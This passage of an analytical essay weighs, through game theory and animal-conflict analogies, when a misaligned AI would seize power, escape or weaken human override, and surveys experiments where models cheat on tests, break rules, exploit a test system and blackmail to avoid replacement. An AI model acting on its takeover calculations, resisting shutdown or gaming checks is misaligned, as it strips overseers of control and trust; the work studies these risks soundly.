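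The explanation is that a queen benefits from her sister's success. Full sisters in this species share three-quarters of their genes in the relevant sense, so a queen who gives way gets 0.75 of the value of the colony through her sister. If the two are evenly matched, fighting brings her 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875, provided they don't both die. If both die with probability *d*, fighting is worth 0.875(1 − *d*), which is less than 0.75 when *d* is above one in seven. By the same calculation, clones should never fight each other, because a clone who gives way still gets the full value of the colony.

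If copies of an AI all wanted the same outcome, they would be like the clones. They would have no reason to compete with one another, and any one of them might accept deletion to help the rest, so people could not rely on a copy's fear of being caught to restrain it. Carlsmith cautions that copies may not share a goal. Each might want power for itself, like clones of a selfish person, and people could then use the copies to monitor one another with more confidence.

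### Who would run the power stations

AI needs people far more than the Ethiopian wolves need the monkeys whose young they spare. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone would destroy itself. People run the power stations and make the spare parts. AI's processors last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in existence. Much of the knowledge this takes is only in engineers' heads.

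AI Impacts considers whether a clever enough AI could work all this out for itself. Perhaps it could, but it would be risking its future on untested skills. It could practise first, but people would notice an AI making chips and maintaining its own power grid much more easily than one lying about its goals. One commenter complained that the argument never approaches these problems as an AI determined to solve them would, and so misses some obvious partial solutions.

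A simpler way around the problem is to keep the people. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of superintelligence, expects an AI to use human infrastructure for as long as it needs to. The AI could take over existing factories and laboratories and use them to build the next stage of its own equipment, until it was completely self-sufficient.

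An AI that depends on people to keep it running has much more reason to avoid killing them than to avoid seizing control. If a world without people were worth only 0.3 to it on a scale from 0 to 1, because most of its hardware would soon fail, it should prefer a peaceful alternative worth 0.6, even if it could kill everyone without any risk. But a world in which it was in control and people kept the power stations running might still be worth nearly 1.

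People disagree about how long AI will depend on humans. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could keep growing its own population if every human died. Cotra, who works for the AI evaluator METR, thinks this will more likely than not be possible within ten years. Lee, a journalist, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

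Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about the physical world. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are of little use today mostly because of poor software, which AI is quickly improving. Lee thinks the hardware is also far behind. A human hand has many touch sensors and can heal, whereas a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory. After seeing small delivery robots work well, he expected them to be everywhere soon, but six years later they were not. He also suspects that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks intact. Cotra replies that companies will profit from training AI on this kind of practical knowledge, and that more capable AIs could learn the rest by trial and error.

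Cotra guesses that keeping today's AIs running takes tens of millions of people. She would like someone to track this number, because an AI that needed only a few thousand people could rely on those it had coerced or who had willingly changed sides. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a society by giving instructions through earpieces to people wearing cameras, a decade or more before robots could do everything. But he thinks the AI would still need tens of millions of people for physical work, such as mining in Chile and climbing telephone poles. Unlike the wolves' need for the monkeys, which will presumably last, an AI's need for people restrains it less as automation spreads, on either view.

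### Gains without a fight

Players in the Hawk-Dove game cannot build up their strength before they compete. Real animals can to some extent, as when a young stag feeds for another year before challenging anyone. An AI might have many more ways to do this without an open contest, such as earning money, renting more computers or persuading its users to give it wider permissions. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* notes that a takeover need not begin as an attempt at one, since an AI might at first seek only slightly more freedom or a slightly better chance of survival.

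A series of small, low-risk steps can make an attempt to seize power worthwhile when it would otherwise be a mistake. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of seizing power today, with success worth 1 and failure worth 0, and a peaceful alternative worth 0.6. Trying today is worth only 0.3, so the AI should not try. Now suppose it can first take ten steps, each of which adds six percentage points to its chance of success and carries a 1% risk that people notice and shut it down. It has a 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, chance of completing all ten, and then a 90% chance of success. The whole plan is worth about 0.81, more than the peaceful alternative's 0.6.

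With a 5% risk at each step, the plan would be worth only 0.54, so the AI should leave things as they are. The same is true for any risk above about 4% per step. Fairly modest monitoring of small steps could therefore deter this AI as effectively as strong defences against the final attempt. But the calculation applies only if the steps are forbidden. If earning money and renting computers are part of the AI's job, nobody will shut it down for doing them.

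Barnett limited his argument to violent or unlawful takeovers, and said it did not apply if people voluntarily handed control to AIs over time. Another commenter asked him about cases in between, such as AIs getting politicians to legalise the heat pollution from self-replicating factories, which would then cover the ocean floor and boil the seas. The example is extreme, but an AI that got the law changed first would avoid most of the drawbacks that Barnett's argument relied on.

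### Human override as a cost

These costs give an AI reasons to leave people in control, but those people may then stop it or change its goal. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a misaligned agent that faces some probability of shutdown and can be sure of preventing it only by confronting humans, at a finite cost. It describes such an agent as wanting to avoid shutdown "at virtually any cost".

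That claim is too strong for an impatient agent. If people have a 5% chance of shutting an AI down each year, and it cares only about the coming year, it should not give up 10% of what it wants in order to prevent shutdown. If it needs to keep running for 50 years, it has only an 8% chance of lasting that long, and a confrontation that requires giving up much more might be worthwhile. The model also includes only one sure way for the agent to be safe from shutdown.

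Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, compares more of the options. He argues that the possibility of human override lowers what an AI can expect to achieve for almost any goal that takes time, if the AI regards that goal as settled. The AI could accept this loss, make itself indispensable, influence the people in charge, remove them, or quietly copy itself to computers that nobody else controls. The best option depends on what the AI would gain and lose from each.

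Suppose an AI would achieve 100 units of its goal if nobody could interfere, but people have a 10% chance of overriding it, which would reduce that by 80 units. By his accounting, the AI loses 8 units on average and can expect to achieve 92.

- **Influence.** A campaign to make override less likely takes 1 unit of effort and has a 50% chance of recovering 5 units. It also has a 1% chance of provoking an override that costs 90 units instead of the 8 expected anyway. On average the AI gains 2.5 − 1 − 0.82, or about 0.7 units. If the chance of provoking people is 5%, it loses 2.6.
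- **Removal.** If the AI would lose 30 units without the electricity, chips and maintenance that people provide, then even free and certain success would leave it with 70, which is worse than 92. If it needed people so little that it would lose only 2 units, success would leave it with 98. With failure worth 0, it should try if its chance of success is above 92/98, or about 94%.

An AI that would never attack people might still work to weaken their control. Clark points out that human organisations already behave this way. Companies almost never overthrow the governments that regulate them, but many lobby those governments or become too big to fail. An AI that plans to leave quietly is harder to deter than one that plans to remove human control, because the threat of a severe response has little effect on an AI that has already gone. The risk that people would notice it leaving and the expense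 of supplying itself afterwards could still deter it.

Clark's most original argument is that an AI whose goal is human welfare would defeat that goal by killing everyone, but might hardly affect it by manipulating the few people who can override the AI. He assumes that about 20,000 people work for the leading AI laboratories and their regulators, out of a world population of 8.1 billion. If the AI simply adds up everyone's welfare, destroying all the welfare of those 20,000 would reduce the total by about 2.5 parts in a million. The argument fails if the AI treats manipulating people as forbidden, or counts the loss of human control as a harm to everyone it governs.

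The main limit of Clark's paper is that its argument covers only "settled" AIs, which see no value in correction because they doubt neither their goals nor their ability to pursue them. An AI that expected people to catch its mistakes would have a reason to keep them in charge. Clark cites the off-switch game, in which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an agent unsure of its true objective can benefit from letting a sufficiently rational human switch it off. He conjectures that settled AIs will be the norm, but concedes that the evidence so far is against him.

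Clark also shows only that the incentive exists, and it could be tiny. If people had only a 0.1% chance of overriding the AI in the example, it would lose 0.08 units on average, and no scheme to prevent this would be worthwhile if it took more effort than that. Hardware failures and rival AIs could easily matter more to the AI. His comparison covers only a single decision, but an AI could first make people less watchful and then remove them, which could turn a bad gamble into a good one, as the ten small steps did.

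Clark gave the premises in abstract form to eight models from different developers, ten times each, to see whether AI systems could reach his conclusion themselves. Six derived the full argument in most of their answers, and 60 of the 79 answers he received included the claim that the agent had a reason to make override less likely or less effective. In an earlier trial, three models did not take this step because the prompt described the override as outside the agent's control. A single AI model scored the answers. The result suggests that current systems can easily find the argument, but Clark accepts that it is not evidence of what any of them want.

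In the table, less restraint means that an AI would have a weaker reason than the animal to hold back.

| Cost | Animal case | AI case | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk of losing** | Stags leave when a rival is clearly stronger | Almost no risk with a decisive strategic advantage, but a high risk among strong rivals that resist | Less restraint as the AI's lead grows |
| **Loss of future prospects** | Animals with no hope of a territory have little to lose | Deletion takes little from a system due for replacement | Less restraint when the peaceful future looks poor |
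| **Injury** | A stag has only one body | One copy is replaceable, but people may shut down all of them | Less restraint if people punish one copy, more if they would shut down all |
| **Loss of a needed partner** | Wolves spare the monkeys that help them hunt | People run the power stations and chip factories | More restraint on killing, little on taking control, and less of both as automation spreads |
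| **Risk in gaining strength first** | A young stag needs another year of feeding | Money, computing power and permissions may come without a contest | Less restraint, unless people monitor small steps |
| **Cost of staying peaceful** | A stag that retreats goes without the harem | People may stop the AI or change its goal | Less restraint if the AI sees no value in correction, though perhaps only slightly |

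## What an AI could gain without seizing power

An agent avoids a damaging fight only if it expects a better outcome from peace. The examples so far used an assumed number for N, the value of the best peaceful alternative. For an AI, N would depend on what humans could sell it, what they would concede to avoid a fight, how much the AI wanted, and whether it believed their promises.

### Why nobody hires ants

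People who doubt that a powerful AI would trade with us often point out that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) argued on the AI Impacts blog that this comparison gets the reason wrong, because ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, mending small cracks and keeping other insects off crops. She estimated that a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and might accept $5. For that, they could probably clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria's floor, while a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour.

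We don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would reward them for it. If they understood that leaving the house would earn them a plate of honey, we would not have to kill them. An AI could talk to us, so this obstacle would not apply.

Grace admits that the comparison is less favourable to humans in another respect, because ants can do many things that we can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything that we can. She replies that this need not happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, so people might remain useful to it for a while. Even someone with no useful skills could offer to move out of the way, but the AI would gain only what it saves by not having to remove them.

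### Work, wages and land

Comparative advantage gives economists a reason to expect trade even when one side is better at everything. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than the other party by doing it. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) gives an example with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

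| | Hours for 10 hot dogs | Hours for 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Freedonia** | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| **Sylvania** | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. But in the time each country takes to make a hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5, so Sylvania gives up fewer buns for each hot dog it makes. If Freedonia trades Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, both countries save time.

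Yudkowsky thinks comparative advantage offers humans little protection, because the calculation assumes that both trading countries will continue to exist. After cars arrived, horses could still pull carts, but their work no longer always paid for their hay. Europeans who reached the Americas could often gain more by taking land than by trading with its inhabitants. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but not whether the wage will be enough to live on.

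Suppose a plot of land feeds one worker, whose work is worth $30 a day to an AI. The AI could earn $100 a day by covering the land with solar panels. A worker who rents the land from someone else will lose it, because he can't outbid the AI. A worker who owns the land can rent it to the AI for nearly $100 a day and live better than before. But if the AI can take the land without paying, the owner does no better than the tenant. All three workers have the same comparative advantage, so the difference comes from who owns the land and whether the AI has to respect ownership.

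*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* makes the same point about labour, arguing that an AI need not pay people it can force to work. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* argues that comparative advantage would lead an AI to trade with people who already had some protection against it, but would not itself protect them. The post argues that countries are different because much of a country's value is in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would need time and effort to rebuild and put to use.

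The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok is more optimistic. In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, he agrees that comparative advantage guarantees people work but doesn't guarantee that they will earn enough to eat. He still thinks humans are unlikely to be replaced as horses were, a comparison he returns to in *What About The Horses?* (2025), because they are far from perfect substitutes for AIs and can therefore specialise. He also expects people to own the AIs and to spend the gains on things that other people make. His point about ownership is a good answer to the worry about wages, but it assumes that people still control the AIs, so it can't be a reason to expect that they will.

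Yudkowsky himself was arguing against the claim that an AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. An AI that surrounded the Sun with energy collectors would lose only about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output by leaving a gap for Earth. Asking it to leave that gap is like asking Bernard Arnault for $77 when he had a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to hand over the money.

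This is a good reply to arguments that rely only on the size of the solar system. But the AI would gain so little by closing the gap that even a faint concern for humans, or a tiny risk of a damaging fight, could be reason enough to leave it open. The risk of a fight might not protect us much, though, because an AI able to surround the Sun could probably kill everyone just by blocking the light.

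### Why a costly war leaves room for a deal

Two sides with nothing to trade can still gain from peace, because they avoid the damage of a war. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon used this idea to ask why states fight at all when they could agree on a division and avoid the losses. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AI.

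Suppose an AI and humanity are dividing resources worth 1 in total, and the winner of a war would take everything. The AI would win with probability 0.7, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. The AI can then expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a war, and humanity 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Any peaceful division that gives the AI between 0.6 and 0.8 is at least as good for both sides as fighting.

More generally, if the AI wins with probability *p* and war reduces the AI's payoff by *a* and humanity's by *b*, both sides would accept any share for the AI from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*. The width of this range is their combined loss from war, *a* + *b*. Goldstein instead assumes that war destroys a fraction of the resources. If it destroys 20% and each side is equally likely to win, each expects 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both do better with any division between 40–60 and 60–40.

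A deal that both sides prefer to war can still be bad for the weaker side. If the AI had a 99% chance of winning a war and the fighting itself would set it back by only 1% of the total, it would demand at least 98% and leave humanity with at most 2%. People might live very well on 2% if AI had made the total much larger, but they would have little say in how the AI used the rest. If the fighting itself set neither side back, no division would be strictly better than war for both.

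Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power. He compares a conflict with a far stronger AI to people stepping on anthills, where the stronger side has almost nothing to lose.

### When the sides cannot agree

Even if there is always a better deal than war, one reason wars happen is that the two sides may disagree about who would win. In the example, no deal is possible if each side is so optimistic that their estimates of the AI's chance of winning differ by more than 0.2, the combined cost of the war. Suppose the AI puts its chance at 0.7, while people put it at 0.4. The AI will hold out for at least 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, and people will hold out for at least 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Together they want 1.1, but there is only 1 to divide.

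Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually likely between humans and AI. An AI's test scores can't be converted into its chance of winning a war, and no war of this kind has been fought to learn from. Both sides would also have reason to bluff. Some people may never take an AI seriously as an opponent and may assume they are certain to win.

A deal can also fail when both sides know the odds but expect them to change. Suppose both sides agree that the AI's chance of winning is 0.7 today and will rise to 0.95 later. Once it has risen, the AI can expect 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 from fighting, so it will demand at least that much and leave humanity with at most 0.15. Humanity can expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from fighting today, so it should attack now.

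Both sides would prefer a permanent division of 0.75 for the AI and 0.25 for humanity. But the AI can't credibly promise to keep to it, because it will be able to demand more once it is stronger. Political scientists call an attack on a rising power a preventive war. Goldstein mentions Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor and some scholars' argument that Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia from growing stronger.

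The example leaves out what humanity would receive in the meantime. Suppose a tenth of the total value arrives before the odds change, and the AI lets people have all of it. People get 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.235, which is better than the 0.2 they can expect from fighting. The AI gets 0.765, which is better than 0.6. But people gain from not fighting only if more than about 6% of the value arrives before the change. If only 2% does, they get at most about 0.17 and should still fight.

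Sudden gains in power are therefore more dangerous than gradual ones, which leave more time for payments like these. Goldstein cites a later argument by Fearon that rational parties may be able to keep bargaining when power shifts smoothly. He worries that AI will gain power suddenly, because new abilities sometimes appear abruptly as models grow and because AI may speed up its own improvement.

In this example the humans have a reason to attack, while the AI would do better to wait. But an AI that expected an attack might strike first, so what it gains from peace depends partly on what it thinks people will do. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne likewise suggest that a desire for power would be more likely to lead to catastrophe if people constantly destroyed and replaced AIs and took what they produced.

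Some disputes are especially hard to settle because the thing in dispute is a source of power. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes less able to make people keep their side of the bargain, and people face the same problem if they let the AI improve itself.

Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and designing AIs that analyse information in similar ways to humans. He also suggests giving AIs territory or a role in democratic institutions. If a fight began, territory would give both sides an obvious place to stop, as coastlines and national borders have in human wars. But land and votes are also forms of power, so even if these concessions satisfied an AI now, they could make it more dangerous later.

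### Contracts with machines

If people promised an AI that they would never attack it, no court could enforce the promise after a successful attack. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose relying on many small agreements instead. They would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages it, as companies already can.

Their argument starts from current law, under which an AI is the property of the company that made it. The company can delete it, retrain it or take anything it earns. Salib and Goldstein model the resulting conflict with these payoffs, where the AI's comes first:

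| | Humans attack | Humans do not attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI does not attack** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Salib and Goldstein doubt that a legal right not to be shut down would solve this. Such a right makes the AI better off only by making people worse off, so the AI would have reason to fear that people would revoke it.

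Trade can make both sides better off. An AI might invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have by attacking.

Without secure property, the AI could not expect to keep what it earned. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of the merchants it imprisoned. The merchants' foreign creditors could not recover their loans, and foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese.

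The model leaves out discounting, and Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. But if each exchange is worth even 0.1% less to the AI than the one before, an endless series of them is worth only 3/0.001 = 3,000, less than the 5,000 the model assigns to winning a war. Trade can be worth more than 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06% per exchange. The model also treats the 5,000 as a single payoff, although a victorious AI could go on using what it had seized. If this brought it more than 3 in the time each exchange would have taken, the total gain from trade would never exceed the gain from a successful attack.

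Even if trade is worth more than an attack, each side has to trust the other to choose it. Suppose a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000 to the AI. If it thinks humans will trade with probability *q*, trading is worth 6,000*q* and attacking is worth 5,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*), so trading is better only if *q* is above one-half. If a lifetime of trade is worth 10,000, *q* only needs to be above one-sixth. Salib and Goldstein recognise that both sides might still attack, and argue that granting rights would help by showing an AI that people intend to cooperate.

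There is evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But this evidence is about people who have similar abilities and can hurt each other, so it applies more to an AI of roughly human power than to a much stronger one.

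Trade would also have to remain worthwhile for the AI. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of computer chips, it might hire people to maintain its servers, because people don't need chips to live and their work frees the AI's chips for finding primes. If it is short of energy, it would do better to seize the power supply, because people use energy too. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a more capable AI might end an energy shortage by inventing fusion power. But an AI short of chips could also use our land and energy to build more chip factories, so a chip shortage might not protect people for long.

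The most serious objection to giving AIs rights is that an AI could use its earnings to become strong enough to take over. Salib and Goldstein reply that, where rights matter, an AI without them would attack anyway, so rights can at worst delay the conflict, though they accept that a later war might be harder to win. Their reply depends on their payoffs, in which attacking is always better than leaving people alone. An AI with a 10% chance of winning and a peaceful alternative worth 0.6 would not attack even without rights. Giving it rights could raise both its chance of winning and the value of peace, so they might make an attack more or less likely.

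To reduce this danger, Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to privacy or a right to improve or copy themselves. They would also make the other rights conditional on an AI not using its wealth to become more able to harm people. An AI with property would have something to lose, so fines and other penalties could deter it. But Salib and Goldstein accept that neither trade nor penalties would restrain an AI that had no use for human work and could defeat humanity with almost no risk or damage.

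### How much would be enough

The share an AI would accept also depends on its goals. The table compares three AIs that can try to seize everything but will get nothing if they fail. The first values resources in proportion to their amount. The second is risk-averse and values a share *s* at √*s*. The third wants 1% of the total and has no use for more. Each figure is the guaranteed share at which the AI would be indifferent between peace and trying to seize everything.

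| Chance of success | Values every unit equally | Risk-averse | Satisfied by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 50% | 25% | 0.5% |
| **70%** | 70% | 49% | 0.7% |
| **99%** | 99% | 98% | 0.99% |

Risk aversion of this kind makes an AI much easier to satisfy when its chance of winning is 50%, but makes little difference when the chance is 99%. The AI that wants only 1% stays easy to satisfy however strong it becomes. For very powerful systems, Shulman's idea of building AIs with modest demands is therefore more promising than risk aversion alone, provided the demands really are modest.

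But as Bostrom's example of the 32 paperclips showed, an agent with a modest goal may still have a use for unlimited resources. An AI satisfied by 1% might want much more to make sure nobody ever took its 1% away. It would be content with its share only if it thought that share was safe, or if getting more took too many resources or was too risky.

Yudkowsky doubts that easygoing AIs would last. He argues that if an AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company that built it would consider it a failure and build another. He also argues that training on hard problems teaches persistence. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a program and obtain a secret file, but the program had failed to start. The model found another fault in the test system, started a new copy of the program, and had it print the file.

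However, an AI could work hard to finish a small job and then stop, so the persistence in the o1 example is only weak evidence that a fixed amount of resources wouldn't satisfy an AI's goals. Yudkowsky has a stronger argument about AIs whose training leaves them with many unplanned goals. If even one of a hundred such goals always benefits from a little more energy, the AI will never have enough. He adds that a lazy AI might build a successor that is not lazy, because that could be the easiest way to get its work done.

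We would therefore need to know that none of an AI's goals was open-ended, which is harder to establish than that most are modest. But an AI may not risk much for an open-ended goal it cares about only slightly. It could get nearly everything it wanted from a small, safe share of the universe and still put some value on the rest. It would then leave people alone unless taking more carried almost no risk.

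### Promises an AI could believe

All these deals are worth less to an AI that doubts people will keep their word. In 2025, Redwood Research proposed making deals with AIs too weak to have much chance of taking over. Suppose such an AI has a 1% chance of seizing all resources, would get nothing if it failed, and thinks there is a 60% chance that people will keep a promise. If it values every unit of resources equally, people would have to promise it more than 1.7% of all resources for it to prefer a deal, since 0.6 × 1.7% is about 1%. If a millionth of all resources would satisfy it completely, promising that millionth would be enough, because a 60% chance of getting all it wants is far better than a 1% chance.

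A larger promise would not restrain this easily satisfied AI if its chance of seizing control rose above 60%, as with the risk-averse AIs in Forethought's 2026 plan. People would instead have to make the promise more believable.

Salib and Goldstein's contracts could build trust gradually. An AI that had been paid for a thousand small jobs would have some evidence that people would pay for the next one. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company can currently promise its AI a share of the proceeds and then legally break the promise. A large payment years from now would be harder to believe in than a small one today, because it would depend on future managers, courts and governments. Developers also control much of what an AI sees, so it might struggle to tell a real offer from a test of its loyalty.

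People would also need to trust the AI, particularly if it was growing stronger. An agent normally has reason to keep its final goals unchanged, but it might miss out on profitable deals if nobody trusted it. Bostrom suggests that it could therefore make keeping its promises one of its final goals and let others verify the change.

This could solve the problem in Fearon's model. The AI whose chance of winning was about to rise from 0.7 to 0.95 could change its goals so that it would never demand more than 0.75. People would then have no reason to attack. The AI would give up the chance to demand at least 0.85 later, but the change would still be in its interest, because it would get 0.75 instead of the 0.6 it could expect from a war today.

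People would need to check that the AI had really changed its goals, because an AI that only pretended to would get the same deal and could break it later. As Goldstein notes, people have little insight into how trained AI systems reach their decisions, so for now they could not rely on such a check. If they learned to check well, an AI might give better proof of its good faith than any human can, because people cannot rewrite their own motives and open them for inspection. The check would only help people trust the AI, so the AI would still need some other reason to trust them.

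## How present AI systems respond when the payoffs change

Researchers can change the stakes for an AI system by editing a few lines of text and then repeat the test hundreds of times, whereas learning what chimpanzees gain by killing their neighbours takes decades of fieldwork. Most of these tests use agents built on language models, which can send emails, edit files or run commands as well as answer questions.

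An agent that does something harmful in such a test may be weighing payoffs, as the conditional reading predicts. But it may also be following its instructions or misreading unclear ones. Or it may be imitating stories, because language models learn from human writing, in which people and robots under threat often lie or fight back.

| Explanation | What should change the behaviour |
|---|---|
| **Weighing payoffs** | A different gain, penalty or chance of success, with the same instructions |
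| **Following or misreading instructions** | Clearer wording, with the same gains and penalties |
| **Imitating human stories** | A different role or plot, with the same instructions and payoffs |

A single change can do several of these things at once. If a prompt mentions a fine, for example, the agent learns both what breaking a rule would cost and how seriously the authorities take violations.

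### A fine for breaking the rules

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant, with orders to keep costs down. Each had to choose a supplier of printer toner under a state regulation that favoured suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so obeying the rule cost the company an extra $2,400. Some prompts also stated a fine and described the chance of an audit in words.

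| Fine | Chance of an audit | Obeying is cheaper if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| **$2,400** | "Unlikely" | Never cheaper |
| **$4,800** | "Possible" | 50% |
| **$7,200** | "Likely" | 33% |

When the prompt stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash obeyed every time. It obeyed 34% of the time with the small fine and every time with the large one. The rise from 34% to 100% is good evidence that the model responds to payoffs, because the rule's wording stayed the same while the expected penalty grew.

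The initial fall is harder to explain by payoffs, since even a small fine makes breaking a rule worse for the company than no fine. Perhaps the model had assumed a harsher penalty until the prompt named one. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result to a study of daycare centres that introduced a fine for collecting children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they saw the fine as a price. If the model also saw the fine as a price, the fine changed how it understood the rule.

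The prompt's wording could also matter more than the fine. When the prompt included the large fine but said the rule was not mandatory, Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier only 18% of the time.

When the prompt stated the rule as a requirement, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick obeyed it at least 90% of the time at every level of fine. In this they resemble Thorstad, who would not rob the bank even if he could get away with it. But when the prompt stated the rule more neutrally, the fine was small, and an employee said the order was urgent, GPT-OSS-120B obeyed 9% of the time and the other two never did. Certified suppliers took at least a week to deliver and the others took two or three days, so a deadline also gave the models more reason to break the rule.

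The company received the savings and paid the fines, so the experiment shows models weighing payoffs on an employer's behalf, but not whether they have goals of their own. Each percentage comes from at most 25 runs and could easily be off by ten percentage points.

Some language-model agents respond to penalties much less than people do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) uses a game in which players decide how many tokens to put into a shared pot. When players can pay to punish one another, people contribute about twelve more tokens in the final round than they do without punishment. The agents contributed between 0.25 and 2.32 fewer, depending on model size.

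### Programming tasks that reward cheating

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave current models 20 programming tasks, none of which an honest agent could fully complete. Each task came with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They instructed the agent to follow the specification and not to edit the tests, and told it that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. They counted it as cheating if the agent edited the tests or wrote its program to pass the contradictory test.

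In half the attempts, the prompt also included a notice that a human auditor would review every change. This raised the chance of detection without changing the task.

| Model | Cheated, no auditor | Cheated, auditor |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.6 Flash** | 100% | 100% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 97% | 75% |
| **Kimi K3** | 95% | 43% |
| **Qwen3.7-Plus** | 68% | 70% |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 67% | 63% |
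| **Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5** | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 seem to have responded to the chance of detection, and the others did not. But Ozer and Nti's planned test combined the first five models, and its result was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests. They compared individual models only afterwards, and added Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.6 Flash after the main experiment. An agent might also infer what its user wants from an auditor's interest in the test file, so the results are only moderate evidence that the two models weighed their chances of detection.

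Threats of shutdown had no visible effect on cheating. The three models that cheated in the main experiment did so in 68% of attempts without pressure and in 67% when the prompt threatened to shut them down. An agent that wanted to keep running and believed the threat should have cheated more. Repeated criticism for failing raised the rate to 86%, perhaps because it made the user seem to care more about passing the tests.

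The best evidence for the instruction explanation comes from a small addition to the prompt. Ozer and Nti told the agents that the specification took priority, that they should leave the faulty test failing, and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. None of the seven models then cheated in 280 attempts. However, the addition changed the payoffs as well as the instructions, because an honest report that had previously looked like failure now counted as success. In terms of the success threshold, this raised N, the value of the best peaceful alternative.

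Simple misunderstanding can't explain most of the cheating. In 97% of the cheating attempts, the agent recognised in its reasoning that the test and the specification conflicted, and in 35% it considered whether anyone would notice. Kimi K3 clearly explained the conflict to the user in 70 of the 83 attempts in which it cheated, as we might expect from an agent trying to reconcile two instructions. Gemini 3.6 Flash didn't do so in any of the 120 attempts in which it cheated.

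Ozer and Nti also tested imitation with written dilemmas, in which the models only had to say what they would do. The models chose the improper shortcut in 1 of 700 answers when answering as themselves, and in 64 of 700 when the prompt told them to assume human impulses, such as stress and a drive for self-preservation. In this human role, a shutdown threat raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate from 25% to 65%, although it made no difference to how often the models cheated on real programming tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the shortcut in 200 dilemmas but cheated in 103 of 120 programming attempts. A model's answers about what it would do under threat may therefore reflect human stories more than its own behaviour.

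*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) tested whether agents would copy another agent that cheated. The two Claude models read that agent's message in more than 90% of cases, never cheated, and usually reported it to the user. Every other model reported it in at most 20% of final reports. Agents in the same situation can behave very differently, so we can't predict their behaviour from the external rewards and penalties alone.

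### Blackmail to avoid replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (June 2025), the best-known experiment on what AI agents do under threat, put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model discovered that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. In another, a rival company asked it for confidential blueprints.

Anthropic varied two motives, the threat of replacement and a conflict between the company's new aims and the model's assigned goal (serving American interests, for example). With neither motive present, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one leaked anything, in one run out of 100. The table shows how often four of the models did harm when at least one motive was present.

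| Model | Blackmail, threat and conflict | Blackmail, threat only | Leaking, conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4** | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| **Claude Sonnet 3.7** | 65% | 1% | 4% |

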